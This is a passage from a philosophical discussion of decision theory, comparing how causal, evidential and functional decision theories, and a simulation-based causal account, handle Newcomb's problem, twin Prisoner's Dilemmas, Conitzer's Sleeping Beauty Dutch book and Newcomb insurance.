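Cooper and colleagues discuss a related difficulty in an appendix, using twins who wear shoes of different colours. Suppose an agent may give credence only to positions in which it would see exactly what it now sees. The twin in red shoes then knows that she isn't the twin in blue shoes, and CDT tells her to defect. Yet the colour of her shoes has nothing to do with the choice, and if the twins' policies match, the best policy for each is to cooperate. Cooper and colleagues therefore let an agent give credence to being any part of the world whose behaviour depends on its policy, even if the agent can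 see a difference.

This reproduces the best policy, but it requires a strong assumption. The twin has to see her own red shoes and still consider that she may be making the choice of the twin in blue. This is easier to accept if a predictor might be simulating her and showing the simulation red shoes. If they are ordinary twins, she has to doubt more than where she is.

Cooper and colleagues mention that EDT can also go wrong when similar positions look different, and cite Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*. A Dutch book is a set of bets that someone accepts one at a time although together they guarantee a loss. In Conitzer's story, Beauty wakes on both Monday and Tuesday, and on Tuesday she doesn't remember Monday. Two coin tosses determine the colours of the rooms, with four equally likely results:

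| | Result 1 | Result 2 | Result 3 | Result 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday's room | White | White | Black | Black |
| Tuesday's room | Grey | Black | White | Grey |

On Sunday, a bookmaker offers her a bet that costs 20 and pays 42 if Tuesday's room is grey. The bet is attractive because it pays 21 on average. Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, he offers her another bet, which costs 24 and pays 33 if Tuesday's room isn't grey. If she accepts every bet, she loses 2 whatever happens.

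Suppose she wakes in a white room. Halfers and thirders both give a probability of 2/3 to Tuesday's room not being grey. Under CDT, the second bet is worth 22 and costs 24, so she refuses it. Under EDT, accepting is strong evidence that she would also accept in a black room, because the two situations are symmetrical. She then expects to win twice if Tuesday's room isn't grey, for a gain of 18, and to lose 24 otherwise:

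(2/3) × 18 − (1/3) × 24 = 4

EDT therefore tells her to accept, and she loses 2 overall. Conitzer explains that in a white room, she counts what she would do in a black room only in the cases where the black-room bet wins. She leaves out the remaining case, in which the first room is black and the second grey, because the white walls rule it out. Beauty could avoid the loss by treating her choice in a white room as no evidence of what she would choose in a black one. Conitzer thinks this is unreasonable, like seeing Kim be kind to someone on her left and concluding nothing about how she treats people on her right.

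Cooper and colleagues' approach to the shoes would also lead Beauty to refuse the second bet. In a white room, she would divide her credence equally among the six awakenings at which the bookmaker might offer it. Four of them belong to cases in which Tuesday's room isn't grey, so she would again value the bet at 22. But she would then be standing in a white room while giving a credence of one sixth to the case in which she never enters one. A causal reasoner who accepted that the room was white would refuse the bet anyway. The twins are a harder case because they cooperate only if they hold the stranger beliefs.

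Conitzer also gives a version without memory loss, in which two Beauties share a bank account. One wakes when there is a white room and the other when there is a black one. If they are psychological twins who follow EDT, they lose money in the same way. Conitzer is more cautious about calling them irrational, since rational players can all do badly in the Prisoner's Dilemma. But the two Beauties want the same thing, unlike the players in that game. Alice and Sue want different things, so a causal decision theorist can accept that they both do badly by defecting without calling either irrational.

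Those who think Alice should cooperate could also stop looking for a causal reason. Leslie (1991) imagines an exact double in another half of the universe who is certain to throw a stone if Leslie does. He can ensure that a bird dies there by throwing a stone here. He calls this "quasi-causing" and says it is just as good as true causation for getting things done, though it isn't true causation. On this view, Alice doesn't have to think she might be Sue.

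### Newcomb insurance

Neal takes his last case from Arif Ahmed. The agent first chooses one box or two as usual, but the transparent box is empty and the opaque one holds either $100 or nothing. Before anyone opens the opaque box, the agent must bet on whether the prediction was right. A bet that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. The predictor is more than 75% accurate, so once the agent has taken the boxes, betting that the prediction was right is the better choice.

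| Plan | Forecast was one-boxing | Forecast was two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Two boxes, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Two boxes, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

Without a simulation, CDT gives conflicting advice in this problem. Each plan that ends in a bet that the predictor was right pays $50 less, whatever the forecast, than some plan that ends in a bet that it was wrong. CDT therefore favours betting against the predictor when the agent compares whole plans, but betting on it when the time comes to bet. CDT also fails to settle on a plan. An agent inclined to take two boxes expects a two-boxing forecast, so taking one box and betting that the predictor was wrong looks better. As the agent leans towards one box, it comes to expect a one-boxing forecast, and taking two boxes looks better again.

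Neal argues that the problem therefore can't exist without fantastic technology. He imagines an agent pressing a button to switch between one box and two until a hidden timer runs out. The agent's final choice depends on when it last pressed the button, which could be affected by an uncomfortable chair or a stray thought about dinner. A predictor that uses categories couldn't predict that timing, so it couldn't be accurate enough about people who follow CDT.

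Suppose the predictor runs an accurate simulation, and the agent gives equal credence to being the simulation and being the real agent. The simulation's choice of boxes determines the forecast, but its bet has no effect. The real agent receives all the money. The table shows the average payoff for each combination of plans. It omits taking two boxes and betting "right", which is always worse than taking one box and betting "wrong".

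| Agent's plan | Other chooser: one box, "right" | Other chooser: one box, "wrong" | Other chooser: two boxes, "wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box, "right" | $125 | $100 | $50 |
| One box, "wrong" | $100 | $75 | $125 |
| Two boxes, "wrong" | $50 | $125 | −$25 |

Some of the instability remains. If the agent expects the other chooser to take one box and bet "wrong", it does best to take two boxes and bet "wrong". If it expects the other to take two boxes and bet "wrong", it does best to take one box and bet "wrong". Since it expects the other to choose as it does, neither plan is stable. But if it expects both of them to take one box and bet "right", it has no reason to change. Neal recommends this plan because it is the only ratifiable one of the four and no plan has an expected value above $125. EDT also recommends it, and the agent will still favor the bet when it has to make it.

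His solution needs more support if the transparent box also contains money. If it holds $40, an agent could take one box 65% of the time, take two boxes otherwise, and always bet "wrong". This agent has no reason to deviate either, and would correct any small departure from its plan. The plan is worth $99.50 on average, so Neal tells the agent to choose the stable plan with the higher value. As with Dorothea's ratifiable policies, causal reasoning doesn't explain how an agent would get from the worse plan to the better one.

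A similar problem arises if the agent works through the original version in order. Suppose it foresees that it will bet "right" and only has to decide how many boxes to take. It then takes one box if it thinks the other chooser is more than 25% likely to do the same. Otherwise it takes two boxes, expects the other chooser to do the same, and ends up with $25. Without a simulation, it would need to think a one-boxing forecast was more than 50% likely to take one box. The possibility of being simulated therefore makes the good outcome easier to reach, but the outcome still depends on the agent's initial expectations.

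Neal doubts that anyone could simulate a wavering agent this well, because a tiny error could change its final choice.

The table gives a causal reasoner's choice in each of the four problems. Each choice requires the assumption listed and also requires the agent to want the same person to benefit whichever position the agent is in.

| Problem | What the model has to assume | What a causal reasoner then does |
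|---|---|---|
| Transparent boxes | The predictor shows the simulation a full box | Takes one box on seeing the million |
| Counterfactual mugging | The simulation believes that the coin landed tails, and the agent can't rule out being the simulation | Pays the $100 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma between twins who know who they are | Each twin thinks that she might be making the other's choice | Cooperates, but defects without this assumption |
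| Newcomb insurance | The simulation is accurate even if the agent wavers, and the agent picks the best stable plan | Takes one box and bets that the predictor was right |

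## Does the simulation account remove acausal influence or redescribe it?

CDT recommends one-boxing to an agent that might be the predictor's simulation. Several rival theories also recommend one-boxing, often even when the predictor simulates no one, and each explains differently how the choice is connected to the money. Whether the simulation account removes acausal influence depends on whether it needs the connections those theories propose.

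### How the rivals explain the million

EDT assumes the least, because it counts one-boxing as evidence of a full box whatever explains the correlation. But it also counts correlations that most people would ignore. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) describes a homeowner who hears a rumour that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. An honest and accurate predictor knows whether the rumour is true. It sends her a letter demanding $1,000 only if exactly one of two things holds: the rumour is false and she will pay, or it is true and she won't. Once she has the letter, paying would be strong evidence that the rumour is false, so EDT recommends paying. But whether the house has termites is already settled, so paying only loses her $1,000.

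Under CDT, the homeowner should refuse, even if the predictor simulates her reading the letter. If she is the simulation, her choice affects only whether the letter is sent, and a homeowner who always refuses loses nothing by receiving it. The simulation account is therefore not equivalent to EDT.

Functional decision theory (FDT), which grew out of Yudkowsky's 2010 timeless decision theory, is meant to recommend one-boxing in Newcomb's problem and refusing the blackmailer. In both theories, the agent chooses the output of the computation it is carrying out, and the predictor evaluates the same computation. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) compares the agent and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, though their designs may differ and neither affects the other. When two physical systems compute the same function,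 Yudkowsky and Soares say that their behaviour "subjunctively depends" on it. Causal dependence is a special case, as when a scribe writes down what a calculator shows. A coincidence, such as both calculators being pink, doesn't count, because buying a green one instead would not have changed the colour of the other.

All three theories weigh outcomes by their probabilities in an imagined situation where the agent does *a*. They differ in how the agent should imagine it:

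EDT: P(outcome | act = a)

CDT: P(outcome | do(act = a))

FDT: P(outcome | do(output of my decision function = a))

Here "do" means setting a variable to a value and changing only what depends on it, causally in CDT and subjunctively in FDT.

FDT doesn't require the predictor to run a simulation, because a mental model or notes on scratch paper are enough if they track the agent's reasoning. It allows Susan to smoke because the lesion doesn't compute her decision. Yudkowsky supported this distinction by imagining a causal reasoner who can bind herself in advance. She would commit to one-boxing, because that would make the prediction more favorable, but she would have no reason to commit to giving up smoking, because that wouldn't change her chance of cancer. The gene-based predictor is harder to classify because it forecasts a choice but, like a lesion, doesn't compute the agent's decision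 function. FDT therefore seems to recommend two-boxing in that case, as the simulation account does and EDT does not.

Drescher (2009), in *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, a talk related to his book *Good and Real* (2006), argues that we can have a choice about things our actions don't cause. Suppose the universe is deterministic. Call a state of the universe "P" if the laws of physics imply that Drescher's right hand is raised a billion years later. By raising his hand now, he can ensure that the universe was in a P state a billion years ago. He hasn't changed the past or caused anything in it. But he couldn't have changed what his hand was going to do either, and we still say he had a choice about that.

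The predictor connects the money in the box to what the agent does, which answers the objection that the money is a separate fact while P is only a roundabout description of what his hand is doing now. In Drescher's version, the predictor takes a detailed snapshot of the agent's surroundings and runs it forward faster than real time, so the box is full if and only if the snapshot was of the kind that leads to one-boxing. Although this predictor runs a simulation, Drescher says that the choice does not cause the money to be there, and he never suggests that the chooser might be inside the snapshot. He thinks one-boxing is right because of what would be true if the agent one-boxed, and admits that he has no formal theory of this "would be if" relation.

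Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, stays closest to ordinary causation. He had been a two-boxer since 1976, but here he defends one-boxing by separating an act from the decision behind it, meaning the whole state of belief, desire and intention that produces the act. If the decision comes before the forecast and the predictor can detect it, then the decision causes both the forecast and the act, and deciding to one-box has the better consequences. A causal graph that leaves out the decision seems to need an arrow running backwards in time from the act to the forecast. Spohn calls this a "shadow arrow", which reflects their common cause.

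Spohn compares two stories about smoking. In one, a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, so someone who has the desire may as well smoke. In the other, the desire itself causes cancer by a route that doesn't involve smoking, so it is better not to have the desire, and hence not to smoke. Spohn thinks Newcomb's problem is like the second story. He concedes that his account is weak where it needs people who have never heard of the problem to have a latent commitment, but replies that people hold many beliefs they have never thought about, such as that Africa has no polar bears. The simulation account needs no such commitment, because the predictor goes through the chooser's deliberation before it fills the box. Roland Poellinger's reply to Spohn, *Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox*, reaches one-boxing by adding non-causal knowledge to a causal model, which Poellinger considers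 closer to Nozick's story.

### Where the agent intervenes

These explanations are easier to compare on a causal graph, where arrows run from causes to effects. In Sjölander's graph for Newcomb's problem, no arrow connects the act and the forecast. Background facts such as age and education influence the forecast and the agent's beliefs and decision theory. The most important arrow, according to Sjölander, runs from the decision theory to the forecast.

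FDT's graph has a similar shape. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) explains that both the act and the forecast depend on the output of the agent's decision function. If only the act depended on it, FDT would give the same advice as CDT. Sjölander remarks on the resemblance, but the two graphs have different uses. Sjölander's policy-maker intervenes from outside by choosing which decision theory to give a population, whereas an FDT agent treats its own function's output as something it can set while deliberating. The graph doesn't show whether the agent is entitled to do so. Sjölander defines CDT as considering interventions on the act alone, so a CDT agent takes both boxes.

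To model a simulating predictor, the graph needs one more node, for the simulated act, between the agent's way of deciding and the forecast. Sjölander's equations would also need to represent an agent that doesn't know which of the two acts is its own. With these additions, the accounts can use the same graph and differ over where the agent intervenes. The last column assumes one perfect simulation and the usual prizes.

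| Account | What the agent takes itself to settle | Gain from one-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| CDT, sure of being real | The real act | −$1,000 |
| CDT, with even credence in being the simulation | Either the real act or the simulated act | $499,500 |
| EDT | The act it observes itself doing, which is evidence about the other | $999,000 |
| FDT | The output that both acts share | $999,000 |
| Spohn | An earlier decision that causes both the act and the forecast | $999,000 |

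The theory in Drescher's book is hard to classify. He has called it "a modified evidentialist theory", but Cooper and colleagues group him with Yudkowsky and Spohn, who use something like causal decision theory and put the agent upstream of the prediction.

### One effect or two

Cooper and colleagues contrast the simulation account with Drescher's and Spohn's theories in the same way as with functional decision theory. In all these theories the agent influences the act and the forecast at once, whereas in the simulation account the agent influences only one of them.

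The contrast affects which outcomes the agent considers. An agent using the simulation account imagines changing either the simulated choice or the real one while the other stays the same. It therefore considers payoffs of $0 and $1,001,000, which arise only if the two choices differ. If the simulation is perfect and the agent is deterministic, neither payoff is possible. An FDT agent facing the same predictor considers only $1,000,000 and $1,000.

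But FDT also requires supposing something impossible, because supposing that a fixed function returns a different answer is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. A causal reasoner only has to suppose that one machine departs from its program while the other runs normally. That is physically impossible if neither machine ever fails, but it isn't a contradiction, and engineers routinely reason about such faults.

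Yudkowsky and Soares have no satisfactory theory of such suppositions. They consider having the agent ask instead what would happen if it used a different decision function, but this doesn't help, because the predictor has modelled the function the agent actually uses. To keep the prediction consistent with the act, the agent would have to imagine the predictor treating its actual function as if it behaved like the other one, which raises the original difficulty again. Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though the conjecture may be impossible to falsify because it is necessarily true. That seems a fair comparison while the agent is undecided, since it doesn't yet know which supposition is impossible, but it doesn't show how the agent should work out what would change.

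With several simulations, the two approaches can also give different advice. Suppose the predictor runs two and fills the box only if both take one box. Let p be the agent's probability that any other copy takes one box. CDT's gain from one-boxing is then

⅔ × p × 1,000,000 − ⅓ × 1,000

This is negative if p is below 0.0005, so an agent nearly certain that its copies will two-box should two-box too, and it gets $1,000. An FDT agent whose copies all compute the same function doesn't need a prior belief about what they will choose. It compares a world where they all take one box with a world where they all take both, and takes one box.

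### The argument that nothing acausal remains

Neal's calculation for a single simulation uses the agent's credence about which chooser it is, the effect of the simulated choice on the box, and the assumption that both choosers want the real agent to have the money. It doesn't use the fact that they choose alike. If a simulation always did the opposite of the real agent, a predictor that relied on it would always be wrong. If the agent had equal credence in being either chooser, EDT would rate the options equally, because whatever the agent chose, the real agent would be equally likely to leave with $0 or $1,001,000. If the agent were sure of being real, EDT would favour taking both boxes by $1,001,000. With equal credence, CDT would still favour one-boxing by $499,500, because an agent that might be the simulation could still cause the box to be full.

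The self-locating step requires the agent and the simulation to have indistinguishable evidence, whereas EDT and FDT require their choices to be connected. A critic could say that the match comes back in at the start, because the agent would not suspect that it was the simulation unless the two were very similar. But they need to be similar only in what they experience. Two people who wake with the same memories in identical rooms may each be unsure who they are and still make different choices.

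The simulation account can also explain the whole difference in winnings between one-boxers and two-boxers, even though the gain it assigns to a single choice is only half of EDT's. When the simulation and the real agent both take one box instead of two, the simulation's choice causes a gain of $1,000,000 and the real agent's choice causes a loss of $1,000, so ordinary causes account for the full $999,000. A shared program or a brain scan explains why the two choosers agree, which leaves nothing here for acausal influence to explain.

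A defender of FDT can answer that CDT gets the right result here by luck, because the result depends on the agent being unable to tell whether it is in the simulation or the real room. If a light went on only in the real room, and the choosers were disposed to ignore it, the simulation would predict just as well. But an agent who saw the light would know that it was real, so CDT would recommend taking both boxes, while FDT would still recommend taking only one. This gives an FDT supporter a good reason to find the simulation account too narrow. But the account no longer supports one-boxing once the ordinary causal reason for it is gone, so the example does not show that the account implicitly relies on acausal influence.

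### The argument that acausal influence comes back in another form

The case for redescription is much stronger when the simulation account is extended to predictors and twins that run no simulations. Cooper and colleagues base their theorems on a dependence function, from which they derive the self-locating beliefs, and deliberately leave open whether the dependence is causal. If a twin's behaviour varies with the agent's policy and nothing physical connects them, the premises already contain the link that needed explaining.

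It is most visible in the local models, which use different simulations for different expected policies. In the medicated twins case, if Dorothea expected always to cooperate, one simulation on each of Theodora's two occasions was enough, and this gave Dorothea a credence of 2/3 that she was simulated.

If Dorothea instead expects always to defect, Theodora cooperates on each occasion with probability √0.1, or about 0.32, and the slope of the dependence function there is about 1.26. One simulation can't produce such a steep response, because Theodora would have to cooperate with probability 1.58 when the simulation cooperated. Two simulations can, if Theodora cooperates with probability 0.32 when both defect and 0.95 when exactly one cooperates. There are then four simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so Dorothea's credence that she is simulated is 4/5.

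So Theodora's method changes with the policy that Dorothea expects to follow, although Dorothea does not cause the change. A modeller could equalise the number of simulations by adding a second, unused one to the first case. But Theodora's responses would still have to vary, since no fixed, finite set of simulations reproduces a square root for every policy. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that in these models the simulations depend on the agent's policy "only evidentially but not causally".

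They reply that a causal reasoner never has to use this dependence. Once Dorothea has a policy in mind, she holds the simulations fixed and asks whether a single different act would do better. She needs to be right about the effects of that act, but not about what would happen under a wholly different policy. Game theorists treat an equilibrium in much the same way, by checking each player's move against fixed expectations about the others. This answers the charge that CDT itself has become evidential. But if a predictor really ran simulations of Dorothea, she could find out how many by counting the machines, and the reply does not explain why she should think that number depends on what she expects to do.

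The theorems' standard of success raises a similar question. They show that CDT, given suitable beliefs, can endorse the ex ante optimal policy, but Cooper and colleagues calculate a policy's value by conditioning on it, as EDT does with an act. The verdict of a purely causal standard would depend on when we apply it. Against the DNA-based predictor, it favours two-boxing once the agent is born, but someone judging from before the birth could imagine setting the genes, which would favour one-boxing. Cooper and colleagues note that their standard is equivalent to a causal one applied from a position where all the dependence is causal. A two-boxer will ask why an agent that has never been in that position should care which policy is best from there.

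How much this matters depends on the predictor. If it scans the agent and then simulates it, the vantage point is real, because before the scan the agent's policy is an ordinary cause of what the simulation will do. The causal and evidential standards then agree, and the theorem shows that an agent can keep to a policy it had causal reasons to adopt. If the dependence comes from genes or from likeness between twins, the theorem supplies beliefs under which CDT permits a policy that EDT would choose. Cooper and colleagues describe the simulation argument as rationalising one-boxing on "causalist, or perhaps pseudo-causalist, grounds". "Causalist" seems right for predictors that run simulations, and "pseudo-causalist" for the others.

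### Two copies, light years apart

Two copies of one deterministic program, running on computers several light years apart, provide a clean test. Each must cooperate or defect within the hour, so neither can receive a signal about the other's choice before making its own. The payoffs are those of the twin dilemma in Yudkowsky and Soares. Each copy gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Each copy's goal is to get money only for itself.

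If the copies receive the same inputs, they are certain to choose alike, but neither can know which one it is. Suppose one copy's screen shows the letter A and the other's shows B, so that each knows which it is. Their inputs now differ, so determinism alone no longer guarantees that they choose alike. But suppose both also know that their program ignores the letter when it makes this choice.

The simulation account gives A no reason to cooperate. A knows that it is A, and its choice doesn't affect what it will receive from B. If q is A's probability that B cooperates, then under CDT cooperating is worth q × $1,000,000 and defecting is worth $1,000 more. As with Alice and Sue, A would still have no reason to cooperate if it didn't know who was who.

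EDT values cooperating $999,000 above defecting, since A's cooperation is conclusive evidence of B's. FDT gives the same figure because one function produces both choices. Drescher would presumably cooperate too. In his version of the dilemma, each player knows that both will find the correct answer, so each reasons that if cooperating is correct, the other will also cooperate. Spohn's account supports cooperation most naturally if the program decided to cooperate before it was copied, since that decision would then cause both acts. If the copies start deliberating only after the computers are separated, neither copy's decision causes the other's, and Spohn would have to appeal to a commitment that the program had all along.

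Under CDT, with q at one half, A values cooperating at $500,000 and defecting at $501,000, yet it knows that it will leave with either $1,000,000 or $1,000. Critics conclude that CDT compares payoffs nobody can get. A causal decision theorist can reply that the figures measure what each act would bring about and are not forecasts, and that defecting brings about $1,000 more whatever B does. But this theorist can no longer say that a predictor has arranged to reward irrational people, because there is no predictor, only another copy facing the same choice. Lewis, who would defect however alike the prisoners were, accepted that consequence. Leslie, who thinks an agent can "quasi-cause" what its exact double does, complained that Lewis did not accept the force of his own points.

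EDT and FDT also have difficulties when the copies are imperfect. If the copies' choices match with probability m whichever choice A makes, EDT recommends cooperating whenever m is above 0.5005, even if they match only because of a similar upbringing. FDT first needs a way to determine whether two slightly different programs compute the same function, or how much one's output depends on the other's. Levinstein and Soares accept that a full version of FDT will need a theory of similarity between algorithms, which they leave to future work.

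A causal reasoner could still reach cooperation with the modified self-locating beliefs described earlier, by giving some credence to the possibility that it is making B's choice on A's behalf. But A knows where it is because it can read the letter on its screen, and nobody inside B's computer is working for A. A has this credence because B will do whatever A does, a fact that EDT and FDT use directly.
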